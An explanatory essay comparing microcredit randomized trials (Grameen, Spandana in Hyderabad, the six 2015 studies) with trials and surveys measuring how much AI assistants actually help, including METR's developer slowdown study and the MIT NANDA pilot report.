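# What microfinance randomized trials teach about measuring the real benefit of AI assistants

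## What were the microcredit trials, and why compare AI assistants with them?

Microcredit means small loans to poor people, usually for a small business. It is part of microfinance, which also includes savings and insurance. The best-known form began in Bangladesh in the 1970s with a lender who required no collateral (property a lender can seize if a borrower doesn't repay), and by 2010 microcredit had reached well over a hundred million families. For most of that time, supporters relied on stories of borrowers who had prospered and on high repayment rates as evidence that it worked. In the 2000s economists began testing it with randomized trials, which give people access to something by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to that access. The trials found modest gains on average, far short of the transformation some supporters had promised.

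People now tell similar stories about AI assistants, the general-purpose language-model systems they use for work, study or advice, and researchers have begun to run similar trials. The microcredit studies are a good place to learn how such trials work because microcredit is simple, a sum of money with rules for paying it back.

### How a group loan works

Banks have long avoided lending to people who want to borrow £100 and own nothing worth seizing. A bank cannot tell the careful applicants from the reckless ones, so it has to charge them all a high rate, and the careful ones then don't borrow.

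The Grameen Bank of Bangladesh found a way around this. *Microfinance*, by Armendáriz de Aghion and Morduch, describes the classic form of its lending. Borrowers, about 95 percent of them women, apply in groups of five, each for her own project. Eight groups make up a "centre" of forty people, who meet a loan officer in the village once a week to collect loans and make payments. The first loan is about £50, repaid in weekly instalments over a year, and each later loan is larger. If one member's loan goes unpaid, all five lose their membership, an arrangement called joint liability. The bank does not force the other four to cover the debt, but they have good reason to, because without Grameen's loans, at an official rate of 20 percent a year, they might have to borrow from a moneylender, who may charge more than 100 percent.

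Economists took an interest in group lending because neighbours know things that a bank does not. Safe borrowers choose one another as partners, so they seldom have to cover one another's missed payments. Group members can see whether one of them is putting the money into a risky scheme. They can also judge whether a woman who reports a bad season really had one.

Lenders enforced joint liability less strictly in practice than in theory. Loan officers saw little sense in expelling four good customers because a fifth had defaulted, so they often removed only the defaulter and found a replacement. In *Microfinance*, a research review with the same title as the older chapter, Cai, Meki and colleagues (2023) conclude that lenders can get high repayment without joint liability, for example by making the next loan depend on repayment of the last.

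The Indian trial, reported in *The Miracle of Microfinance?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015), studied Spandana, a for-profit lender that was opening branches in Hyderabad. Spandana lent to groups of six to ten women who chose one another and took joint responsibility for their loans. A first loan was 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time. Interest was 12 percent of the original sum, so a borrower owed about 11,200 rupees over 50 weeks, or 224 rupees (roughly $4.50) a week. The true annual rate was about 24 percent, because she paid interest on the full amount but held only about half of it on average as she repaid the loan.

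### From one village to the Nobel Prize

The economist Muhammad Yunus was teaching at a university in Bangladesh when famine struck in 1974. In the village next door, he recalled in his *Nobel Lecture* (2006), he found 42 people who had borrowed a total of $27 from moneylenders, and he put up the money himself. When a bank refused to lend to the poor, he guaranteed the loans, and the borrowers repaid on time. In 1983 he founded a separate bank, the Grameen Bank, which by 2006 was lending to nearly seven million people. Yunus gave its repayment rate as 99 percent and said that, by the bank's own survey, 58 percent of its borrowers had risen above the poverty line.

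In October of that year the Norwegian Nobel Committee (2006) divided the Peace Prize equally between Yunus and the bank, and said that "micro-credit must play a major part" in the effort to end poverty. Lenders elsewhere had already copied the model. Banerjee and colleagues cite a count by the Microcredit Summit Campaign, in which the number of very poor families with a microloan rose from 7.6 million in 1997 to 137.5 million in 2010.

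A backlash came in 2010, when an official in Andhra Pradesh, whose capital was Hyderabad, accused the lenders of making "hyperprofits off the poor" after reports of suicides among over-indebted people. Banerjee and colleagues were struck by how little evidence either side had. Stories of a thriving shopkeeper and a ruined one may both be true, but neither shows what a loan does for the average borrower.

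### What would have happened anyway

Even if the 58 percent figure is exact, some of those families would have escaped poverty without a loan, because the economy of Bangladesh was growing or because a son found work in the city. The effect of the loan on a family is the difference between its income with the loan and the income it would have had over the same period without it. Nobody can observe that second income, called the counterfactual, so any claim about benefit depends on an estimate of it.

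Neighbours who did not borrow are a poor comparison group. People who choose to borrow differ from people who do not, and lenders choose where to open branches, so a gap between clients and non-clients may have existed before the first loan (selection bias).

To get around this difficulty, the Hyderabad researchers randomly chose 52 of 104 poor neighbourhoods in 2005, and Spandana opened branches only in those. Because the choice was random, the two sets of neighbourhoods should be similar on average in everything, including things that surveys don't record, such as ambition or business ability. The households in the other 52 neighbourhoods are the control group. Their later incomes and purchases are used to estimate what would have happened in the first 52 without Spandana. The team surveyed about 6,850 households across both sets 15 to 18 months after the branches opened, and surveyed the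 same households again two years later. The groups will always differ somewhat by luck, and the likely size of that difference depends heavily on how many units were randomly assigned, which here was 104 neighbourhoods, far fewer than the 6,850 households.

The Hyderabad trial was the first to test the standard group loan. In January 2015 the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published it with five others, from Bosnia, Ethiopia, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. Cai and colleagues compare the designs, which vary a good deal.

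| Country | What chance sorted | Setting | Who is liable for the loan | Yearly interest | Length of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | Individual applicants | Urban and rural | Borrower | 22% | 14 months |
| Ethiopia | Communities | Rural | Group | 12% | 36 months |
| India | Communities | Urban | Group | 24% | 40 months |
| Mexico | Communities | Urban and rural | Group | 100% | 16 months |
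| Mongolia | Communities | Rural | Group or borrower | 24% | 19 months |
| Morocco | Communities | Rural | Group | 13.5% | 24 months |

The Bosnian trial, unlike the others, randomized individuals. The researchers took loan applicants whom the lender would narrowly have turned down and randomly chose which of them got a loan. Nearly everyone offered a loan took it, which gives a trial more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting an effect that exists. But the result applies only to applicants the lender thought slightly too risky, and a trial of this kind misses effects on the people around them. Randomizing whole communities captures those wider effects, at least within the community, but most of the households in it never borrow.

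### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

Spandana had expected 80 percent of eligible households to borrow. At the first survey, only 26.7 percent of households in its neighbourhoods had a microloan from any lender, compared with 18.3 percent in the control neighbourhoods, where rival lenders had moved in. The trial therefore compared places where microcredit was easier to get with places where it was harder to get. The average difference between everyone with the offer and everyone without it is the effect of the offer, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. This average includes the many households that ignored the offer.

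A family that is wondering whether to borrow wants a different number, the average effect on those who borrow because of the offer. This is the effect of use, and one can often work it out from the effect of the offer:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ difference in take-up between the two groups

Take-up is the share of people who use a product, in this case a loan. Suppose 250 of 1,000 households borrow when offered a loan, and 50 of 1,000 borrow without the offer. Take-up is then 20 percentage points higher in the offered group, so the offer has produced 200 additional borrowers. If the offer also raises average monthly profit by $2, the offered group earns $2,000 a month more in total. If all the additional profit went to those 200 borrowers, each of them gained $10 a month, which is $2 divided by 0.20.

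The calculation holds only if the offer affects nobody except those who take it up. Suppose the new businesses draw customers away from the other 800 households, and each of these loses 50 cents a month. For the average gain to still be $2, the 200 borrowers must have gained $2,400 between them, or $12 each. If each of the 800 had instead gained a dollar from the borrowers' spending, each borrower would have gained only $6. The trial yields the same $2 in every case, so we can't tell from that figure alone which case is true.

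Banerjee and colleagues reported the effect of offering loans because the offer might also affect families that never borrowed. New loans might change local wages and prices, and a family might save less once it knew it could borrow in an emergency. *Estimating the impact of microcredit on those who take it up*, a study in Morocco, had a stronger case for estimating the effect of borrowing itself. It reported that 13 percent of households took a loan in the villages where loans were offered, and none did in the control villages. It also reported suggestive evidence that the results came mainly from borrowers. If the whole effect came from borrowers, an average effect of $1 per household would correspond to almost $8 per borrower in Morocco, and to almost $12 with Hyderabad's 8.4-point difference in borrowing.

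Multiplying in this way makes an effect look larger but no more certain, because the margin of error grows in the same proportion. The effect of use describes only people who borrowed because of the offer. It leaves out those who would have found a loan anyway, including the long-standing clients whose stories had made microcredit famous. For a government deciding whether to support new branches, the effect of the offer is usually more useful, because the government can make credit available but can't make anyone borrow.

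### AI assistants and "uplift"

The same design works for an AI assistant with few changes. A company might give paid accounts to a randomly chosen half of its staff. The account is the offer, and working with the assistant is the use. Staff without an account may use a free chatbot on their phones, much as control households in Hyderabad borrowed from Spandana's competitors.

Researchers call such a trial a human uplift study. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define it as a study that uses a randomized trial or a similar method to measure how much access to an AI system, or use of it, changes human performance on a task relative to a counterfactual. They interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies, and discussed 16 studies with them. Biology, especially biological risk, was the most common subject. The median study had 110 participants,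 far fewer than the thousands of households in Hyderabad.

"Uplift" is an unfortunate name because it suggests that performance must go up. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer, since some of the studies find no improvement from access to AI. The word also sounds positive, but seven of the 16 studies tested whether an AI system could help someone do serious harm, and in those a large uplift is a warning. In this report, "uplift" means any change in performance, including a decline.

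Trials that involve AI are on track to make up one in five of the trials that economists register, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier, according to *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a policy research institute. The count includes image recognition and other machine learning, so assistants account for only part of it. J-PAL, a research network that has done much to spread randomized trials in economics, counts among its founders Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo of the Hyderabad trial, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for that approach. Its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) describes completed studies of AI programs as "still scarce" and cautions that usage data alone cannot show that a tool improves anyone's learning, health or income.

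Dean Karlan worked on the Mexican microcredit trial and co-wrote *Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit*, the paper that introduced and summarized the 2015 set. He was later chief economist of the US Agency for International Development. At an AI summit in India in early 2026, he said of AI tools that "there's more hype, there's more excitement, than actual evidence" of their impact, as Davison reported in *AI tools that actually do something* (2026). Karlan was speaking of AI in development work generally. His own talk at the summit, which J-PAL lists in its programme for the *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), was about machine learning that helps to direct public services in Togo, not about chatbots. He was judging the state of the evidence, and his remark leaves open whether assistants work.

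In an essay on AI and development, Fairless lists microfinance, blockchain and mobile phones among development's past cycles of over-promising and under-delivering, and sees AI as the next. The list also includes "the randomistas", the economists who championed randomized trials, so on this view the method was oversold too.

Spandana let its clients spend their loans as they chose, on a sewing machine, a wedding or an older debt, and people use AI assistants for equally varied purposes. Anyone measuring the benefit of either therefore has to decide which outcomes to measure. The Hyderabad team asked about business profits and household spending, and also about health, schooling and the standing of women in the family. The modest average effect of small loans is no reason to expect a modest effect from assistants. An assistant leaves nobody in debt, and its makers may replace it with a better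 one before a trial ends, whereas a loan of 10,000 rupees stays the same.

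## Why did success stories mislead, and do they mislead about AI?

Before the trials, the evidence for microcredit included success stories, repayment rates, and comparisons of borrowers with people who had not borrowed. Much of this evidence was true, but none of it gave a good estimate of how borrowers would have fared without the loans.

### "My ears and eyes"

Rupert Scofield, president of the microlender FINCA, which had close to two million clients, defended the older evidence after the six trials came out, in *The evolving microfinance revolution has yet to run its full course* (2015). Forty years earlier he had lent 800 Guatemalan farmers $50 each, as six bags of fertilizer, and all but one repaid in full with 12 percent interest. He wrote that most of the farmers wore rags and their families were close to starving when he arrived, and that two years later they dressed better and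 their children ate better. He conceded that he had no control group and that the 800 might have done better than their neighbours because they were smarter or had better land, but wrote that for him "it was enough to trust my ears and eyes."

He was probably right about what he saw. Fertilizer raises yields, so the loans may well have caused much of the improvement. But comparing the same farmers before and after the loans also includes the effects of two years of weather and maize prices. It overstates the value of help that arrives at a bad time, because some families who are close to starving one year would have recovered by the next without help.

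Repayment rates, such as the 99 percent that Yunus gave for the Grameen Bank, show that borrowers found the money to repay. That money may come from a borrower's profits, but it may also come from her husband's wages, smaller meals or another loan, and under joint liability her neighbours have reason to press her to repay. Women who borrowed in Malawi once told Scofield that they felt they were "only working for FINCA" because so little remained after they had repaid, yet they counted as successes in the lender's statistics.

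Scofield also pointed to continued demand, asking why borrowers had not left if the loans did not raise their incomes. He put the global microfinance portfolio at just under $80 billion in 2011 and probably close to $100 billion by 2015. Morduch (2019), in *Why RCTs failed to answer the biggest questions about microcredit impact*, calls the same question a fundamental puzzle. Part of the answer is that people can value a loan without earning more from it. Scofield's daughter, an intern on a client survey in Nicaragua, reported that many of the women had no business and spent the money on clothes or home repairs. Continued demand is evidence that borrowers get something they want, but it doesn't show how much the loans reduce poverty.

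### Who borrows, and where lenders go

Comparing borrowers with non-borrowers looks like an improvement, since both groups live through the same weather and prices. It brings in selection bias instead. The gap that a researcher observes between the two groups has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the loan on borrowers + gap that would have existed without the loan

Suppose borrowers earn $60 a month and their neighbours who did not borrow earn $50. If the borrowers are the more able people in the village, they might have earned $57 without a loan, so the loan accounts for only $3 of the $10 gap. But some people borrow because a relative is ill or trade has collapsed. If the borrowers would have earned only $45 without a loan, it added $15, and the comparison understates its effect. A survey would find the same $60 and $50 in both cases, so those figures alone can't show how much the loan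 helped.

Lenders' choices about where to operate also bias the comparison. A lender that opens branches in busy market towns will have clients who would have prospered anyway. Another may seek out the poorest villages, and its clients will then look worse off than people elsewhere even if the loans help them. Researchers can adjust for age, schooling and land, which surveys record, but seldom for a sick relative. Because the bias can run in either direction, discounting every success story by a fixed amount won't correct it.

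However, some of the difference between the stories and the trials may be real. Morduch points out that the trials measured only people whom lenders reached as they expanded, and that the earliest clients may have gained more. Scofield's account suggests how. FINCA's first clients already had businesses and were paying moneylenders up to 10 percent a day, or about $150 a month on a $50 loan. FINCA charged 3 percent a month, or $1.50. A woman who switched was far better off even if her sales didn't grow. Someone who joined twenty years later and wasn't borrowing from a moneylender would not have saved this interest.

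### The Bangladesh estimate

Economists knew about selection bias well before the trials and tried to remove it with statistics. Pitt and Khandker's *The Impact of Group-Based Credit Programs on Poor Households in Bangladesh* (1998), the most influential attempt, used a survey of 1,798 households in 87 villages, whom interviewers had visited three times in 1991 and 1992. Some villages had lending groups and others had none, and the lenders officially served only households with half an acre of land or less.

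That rule suggests a way to avoid selection bias. Researchers can take the difference in spending between households below and above the half-acre limit in villages with a lender, and subtract the same difference in villages without one. This removes the effects of a village's general prosperity and of the ordinary disadvantage of owning little land, so what remains should be the effect of credit. Pitt and Khandker used a more elaborate model based on the same idea. They estimated that a household's yearly spending rose by 18 taka for every 100 taka lent to women, and by 11 taka for every 100 lent to men. Yunus used to say that 5 percent of Grameen's borrowers rose above the poverty level in a typical year, a figure extrapolated from these estimates.

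Roodman and Morduch (2009), in *The Impact of Microcredit on the Poor in Bangladesh*, a working paper revised until 2013, rebuilt Pitt and Khandker's analysis and could not find the half-acre rule in the data. In the villages with lenders, 203 of the 905 borrowing households had owned more than the limit before they borrowed. Pitt and Khandker had counted all of them as eligible, so eligibility depended partly on the choice to borrow, which the method was meant to avoid. Yet when Roodman and Morduch applied the rule strictly, the estimated benefit of lending to women grew. The rule's absence undermined the comparison with an experiment, but it had not produced the estimated benefit.

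The size of the estimate depended more on a smaller decision about how to enter people who had not borrowed. The model used logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so Pitt and Khandker entered each non-borrower as having borrowed one taka. The smallest actual loan was 1,000 taka. Because logarithms treat equal proportions as equal steps, the model treated going from no loan to the smallest loan as the same step as going from 1,000 taka to a million, though nobody in the survey had borrowed more than 58,800. Entering ten taka instead of one, a trivial difference in money, would have changed the estimated effect of each extra taka.

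Roodman and Morduch also found that the estimate was unstable. The method searches for the effect that best fits the data, and here it found two candidates, one clearly positive and the other slightly negative. When they removed the 16 observations with the highest spending, which came from 14 households and made up 0.4 percent of the sample, the two merged into one near zero. They concluded that these data could not settle whether microcredit had helped in Bangladesh, and they warned readers not to treat the lack of evidence that it helped as evidence that it had failed.

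Pitt (2014), in *Re-Re-Reply to "The Impact of Microcredit on the Poor in Bangladesh"*, objected that dropping households because they spend a lot distorts a study of spending. He argued for instead dropping equal numbers of the observations that the model most overpredicts and most underpredicts. When he dropped 16 of each, loans to women and loans to men both had positive and statistically significant effects. He also rejected a simpler model that Roodman and Morduch had used as a check, because it estimated the demand for credit partly from households that had no chance to borrow.

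The objection to trimming by spending is fair, but Pitt's recovered result depends on a further step. His procedure tests for hidden differences between borrowers and others, and if it finds none, it stops correcting for them. The test can miss a real difference, and the analyst is then comparing borrowers with non-borrowers, adjusted only for what the survey recorded. Sixteen years after the original paper, economists were still arguing over how to treat a few well-off families. The Hyderabad researchers could avoid most of this argument because they had chosen the neighbourhoods at random.

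Evidence of harm had the same weakness. Rahman's *Micro-credit initiatives for equitable and sustainable development* criticized Grameen's loans to women based on research in one village. Close study of a single place can reveal how a loan hurts someone, which a large survey may miss, but it can't establish how common the harm is. The reports of suicides in Andhra Pradesh were also hard to interpret because families in distress are more likely to borrow. Some of those families would have been in trouble even without a microlender, though microlenders may have ruined others.

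### Sixteen developers and their estimates

Someone using an AI assistant is in much the same position as Scofield among his farmers. They see the work get done, but not how long it would have taken without it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 that recorded both how long people took and how much time they thought they had saved.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR, which ran the study, paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and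 without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 jobs, allowing AI on 136 and prohibiting it on 110.

Assigning jobs rather than people suits a small trial because every programmer works under both conditions, so a fast programmer can't skew the result by landing in one group. It also avoids the selection bias that arises when programmers choose to use AI where they expect it to help, which would mix the tool's effect with the choice of job. On jobs where AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They logged their own hours for each job, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

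| Source of the estimate | Change in time per job when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The programmers, before starting | 24% less |
| The programmers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it and afterwards believed they had needed 80, but the logged hours imply 119. The measured figure is imprecise because the study had so few people and jobs, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. Judging by the programmers' own forecasts, the AI group also happened to get slightly harder jobs. Without an adjustment for that, the estimated slowdown would have been 34 percent.

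The programmers' forecasts of how long each job would take tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6. But they misjudged the difference AI made, and their experience could not have corrected them because each of them did each job only once. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing instructions, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted less than 44 percent of what Cursor generated. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt quicker, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that people were trading speed for ease.

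Allowing AI slowed the programmers down even though they didn't have to use it. Scofield's argument from demand would predict no harm, because a programmer who noticed a delay would simply stop using AI. The argument failed here, at least if the programmers wanted speed. Becker and colleagues list five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown: over-optimism about AI, the programmers' deep familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the unreliability of the AI's output, and the unwritten knowledge that the models lacked.

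Several of these factors don't apply to a newcomer writing a small program from scratch, and earlier trials with simpler, artificial tasks found speedups of 21 and 56 percent. The programmers in METR's trial also knew when they were using AI, which could have changed how they worked. Most importantly, the 19 percent slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR thinks programmers probably got more speed from AI by early 2026, although its later experiment gave only weak evidence of how much.

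The evidence for the gap between belief and measurement is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. One end of the confidence interval for the measured effect was close to zero, but the whole interval was far from the 20 percent time saving that the programmers reported. METR (2025) called people's poor estimates of their speedup the more robust finding and thought it more likely to hold in other settings. It still headlined the slowdown because it had measured one and did not want to play down an unexpected result.

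### Asking people how much AI helps

Most evidence about AI at work still comes from asking people. In a survey published in May 2026, METR did this more carefully than usual, asking 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. They included software engineers, academics, researchers and company founders. The distinction matters because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

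METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. It recruited partly through its own contacts and partly by email, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, so respondents may have unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they learned caution from the earlier trial or because they overreacted to it. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

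Respondents also looked back a year, and their median estimate was that in March 2025 they produced 1.3 times the value they would have produced without AI. The programmers in the trial believed roughly the same that spring, although by their logged hours they worked more slowly with AI. The two groups did different work and answered different questions, so the similarity proves little about any one respondent, but it suggests that the belief was widespread.

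An error like the programmers' would not eliminate the gains people report for 2026. Working three times as fast means taking 67 percent less time. If respondents overestimated the saving by the same 39 percentage points, the true saving would be 28 percent, or about 1.4 times the speed. If the error is instead treated as a ratio, the programmers took about one and a half times as long as they thought, which would reduce a threefold gain to a twofold one. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, and METR says it is hard to tell how far surveys overstate gains.

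One of the survey's results resembles the argument from demand. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because the answers varied wildly, an AI model estimated the salaries, and much of the benefit of a productive employee goes to the employer anyway. People who would give up that much pay clearly like working with AI, as many of Scofield's clients liked having access to a loan.

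### The 5 percent that paid off

Weak evidence has spread just as easily among people who doubt AI. In August 2025, Estrada (2025) reported in *Fortune* on *The GenAI Divide*, a study from NANDA, an MIT project on AI agents. She wrote that about 5 percent of companies' AI pilot projects had rapidly increased revenue, and that the vast majority had stalled with little or no measurable effect on profit. Shares of many technology companies fell sharply that week, and Kahn (2025) blamed the study.

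The 5 percent was a share of all the organisations, including the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. Wiblin, an interviewer at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, went back to the report and found that 60 percent of the organisations had looked into custom-built AI tools, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put a tool into successful use. So a quarter of the organisations that piloted a custom tool succeeded with it. The 5 percent also didn't count the use of tools such as ChatGPT, which staff at more than 90 percent of the companies regularly used for their work.

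The MIT NANDA report also counted a project as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, which Wiblin says had to appear within six months. A project that broke even counted as a failure. In Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), a critic named Werbach likewise says that "unsuccessful" in the report does not mean "zero returns", and adds that he could find no support in it for the 95 percent claim.

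The sample was also small. *Fortune* reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin says the report used 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. If the 5 percent came from the interviews, as he thinks, it represents two or three companies. Even if the 52 had been a random sample of firms, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent. Wiblin also notes that all four authors were working on AI agents, which the report recommended as the remedy, and that the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. Yunus's figure of 58 percent of borrowers out of poverty also came from an interested party, the lender's own survey.

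Even an accurate failure rate for AI pilots would need a comparison. Goedecke, a blogger, collected estimates for ordinary corporate computing projects, including failure rates of 84 percent in one study and 61 percent in another. Definitions of failure differ, but the share of AI pilots that fell short, three-quarters, is between those rates. A firm whose profits stayed flat during its AI pilot might also have earned less without it.

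## What did the microcredit trials find?

The six trials published in 2015 followed more than 37,000 people, according to *Microcredit does not live up to promise of transforming lives*, an announcement by the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action. To make the results comparable, the teams and the journal's editor, Esther Duflo, agreed on a shared list of outcomes and, as far as possible, a shared way of calculating them. A team that has to report every outcome on the list can't publish only the favorable ones.

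Most of the figures in this table come from *Microcredit RCTs in Development* by Bédécarrats, Guérin and Roubaud (2019), a long and mostly hostile review of the six papers.

| Country | People or households surveyed | Extra borrowing due to the offer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 995 | 98.5 |
| Ethiopia | 6,263 | 25 |
| India | 6,862 | 8.4 |
| Mexico | 16,560 | 8 to 11 |
| Mongolia | 964 | 50 |
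| Morocco | 5,551 | 9 to 17 |

Mexico and Morocco have two figures for borrowing because the lenders' records show more loans than people reported to interviewers.

### More business but no more income

J-PAL's *Microcredit*, a summary last updated in 2023, covers the six trials and an earlier one from the Philippines. In five of the seven countries, access to credit helped businesses grow on some measure, such as revenue, investment or stock. Average profits rose only in Morocco, by 22 percent, and the gains there came mainly from larger businesses and from families that already farmed and kept animals.

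No team found a significant rise in total household income. In Morocco, people who earned more from their own farms and businesses did less paid work for others, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Elsewhere the extra business activity earned very little.

Income is hard to measure in a family that sells vegetables one day and does building work the next, so economists often prefer to track consumption, roughly what a household spends on living. Four of the six teams measured total consumption and none found an increase. The Center for Global Development's *Six newly published RCTs show limited impacts on poverty* (2015), a commentary from the same month, reports that the Mongolian loans raised consumption, but the introduction to the six papers reports only a rise in food consumption there. In Ethiopia, families in the areas with new lending became less food secure.

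Spending on "temptation goods" fell in Bosnia, India, Mexico and Morocco. In Hyderabad, these were things local people had said they would like to spend less on, such as alcohol, tobacco, gambling and snacks outside the home. The introduction to the set suggests several reasons for the fall, including the pressure of repayments and better self-discipline. Bédécarrats and colleagues object that a tea shop is also where a trader hears about prices and jobs, and that money spent on a neighbour's festival often comes back later as a gift. The fall is one of the firmer results because it appeared in four countries with very different lenders, but it doesn't show that families were better off.

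Microcredit had little measured effect on schooling or on women's power to make decisions at home. Six of the seven studies in J-PAL's review examined children's schooling, and none found an effect. Four measured women's decision-making power. Three found no change, and the fourth, in Mexico, found a small increase. The Mexican lender had made empowerment part of its product, so the loans may not have been the only cause.

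### The Hyderabad results

Spandana's arrival in Hyderabad changed whom people owed money to more than how much they owed. Before the trial, 68 percent of households had a loan, usually an informal one from a moneylender, a relative or a shopkeeper. At the first survey, the share with an informal loan was 5 percentage points lower in Spandana's neighbourhoods than in the control neighbourhoods. The average household owed microlenders about 1,290 rupees more and informal lenders about 1,070 rupees less, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues found no significant difference in total debt. Some families had used the new loans to pay off more expensive ones, as Spandana wanted.

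The table below shows the main results from that survey. A result is statistically significant at the 10 percent level if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in ten.

| Outcome | Control neighbourhoods | Difference in Spandana neighbourhoods | Significant at 10 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New businesses per 100 households, past year | 5.3 | +1.5 | Yes |
| Business investment per household, past year (rupees) | 280 | +391 | Yes |
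| Business profit per household, monthly (rupees) | 745 | +354 | No |
| Wage income per household, monthly (rupees) | 2,988 | −526 | No |
| Hours worked by household head and spouse, weekly | 57.8 | +3.2 | Yes |
| Total spending per person, monthly (rupees) | 1,419 | +10 | No |
| Spending on durable goods per person, monthly (rupees) | 116 | +20 | Yes |
| Spending on temptation goods per person, monthly (rupees) | 84 | −9 | Yes |
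| Spending on festivals per person, monthly (rupees) | 69 | −14 | Yes |

The extra 354 rupees of profit, about $7 at the time, is almost half of what the average control household made from business. But that average was low because most households had no business. The typical household spent about 6,500 rupees a month, so the extra profit would not have changed its life, as Banerjee and colleagues wrote.

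Among businesses that existed before Spandana came, average monthly profit was 2,105 rupees higher in its neighbourhoods than in the control neighbourhoods, or about double. Nearly all of the difference came from the most profitable 5 percent, a group of 81 businesses. For the other 95 percent, profits were much the same in both sets of neighbourhoods.

New businesses did worse in Spandana's neighbourhoods than in the control neighbourhoods. The median new business earned 1,250 rupees a month less, and new businesses had fewer employees. Banerjee and colleagues think the loans drew in people whose ideas had not been worth pursuing before, so credit probably did not damage these firms. New owners in Spandana's neighbourhoods were more likely to sell food, which required about 930 rupees of equipment, and less likely to drive rickshaws, which required about 12,700. Almost all the additional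 businesses belonged to women, who had fewer trades open to them.

The clearest change was that families spent more on durable goods such as gold, motorcycles, televisions and refrigerators. They paid for these by working longer hours in their own businesses and spending less on festivals and on temptation goods such as snacks and tobacco. The increase of 20 rupees per person a month on durables almost matches the cut of 23 on temptation goods and festivals. A family that found it hard to save could use the weekly repayments to turn many small sums into one large purchase.

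To test for wider social change, the researchers combined 16 outcomes into one index. It included women's say over household purchases, spending on school and medicine, and teenagers' school enrolment. They found no difference in the index. Teenage girls worked about two hours a week less in Spandana's neighbourhoods, which at least eases the worry that a family business pulls girls out of school to work.

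After the first survey, Spandana also opened in the control neighbourhoods, so the second survey compared families that had been able to borrow for different lengths of time. Households in the neighbourhoods where Spandana opened first had about 25 percent more business assets, but their profits and spending were not significantly higher.

### What an insignificant result leaves open

A finding of "no significant effect" can be consistent with a range of effects, though people often read it as "no effect". In Hyderabad, the best estimate was that Spandana's arrival raised total spending by 10 rupees a month per person. The 90 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from a fall of 52 rupees to a rise of 72. Since people spent 1,419 rupees on average, that is a range from about 4 percent less to 5 percent more. A city official deciding whether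 to welcome a microlender can learn from this that Spandana's arrival did not raise average spending in a neighbourhood by much, at least within 18 months.

The Hyderabad result is much less informative for a family deciding whether to borrow. Dividing the best estimate by 0.084, the difference in borrowing rates, suggests that borrowing raises spending by 122 rupees, or 9 percent. The interval widens by the same factor, and Banerjee and colleagues report in a footnote that it runs from a 43 percent fall in spending to a 60 percent rise. The data therefore cannot rule out either the miracle that supporters described or a disaster for a poor family.

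The same is true of the social index. Banerjee and colleagues could rule out an effect of the offer larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation (a common measure of how much households differ). An effect that small would hardly matter. Dividing by 0.084 again gives a range for borrowers from roughly half a standard deviation worse to 0.6 better, and few social programmes achieve a change that large.

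The other trials left similar gaps. The Center for Global Development commentary converts their results to dollars adjusted for local prices. The estimated effect on profits ranged from nothing in Mongolia to more than $700 a year in Bosnia, and the effect on consumption ranged from a loss of $700 a year in Bosnia to a gain of $600 in Mongolia. Many of these estimates were statistically insignificant, so a summary table would show them as blanks or dashes. In J-PAL's table, a dash can mean that researchers measured an effect close to zero or that they could not tell a large gain from a large loss. Later researchers have tried to narrow the ranges by pooling the trials.

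### "Modestly positive, but not transformative"

Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman, who wrote the introduction to the six papers, summed up the effects as "modestly positive, but not transformative". By "transformative" they meant the change that supporters had claimed, in which a small loan starts a business that lifts the family out of poverty. The trials did not support that claim. The benefit was mostly greater choice, as people used credit to expand a business, replace an expensive debt, buy something large or change how they worked.

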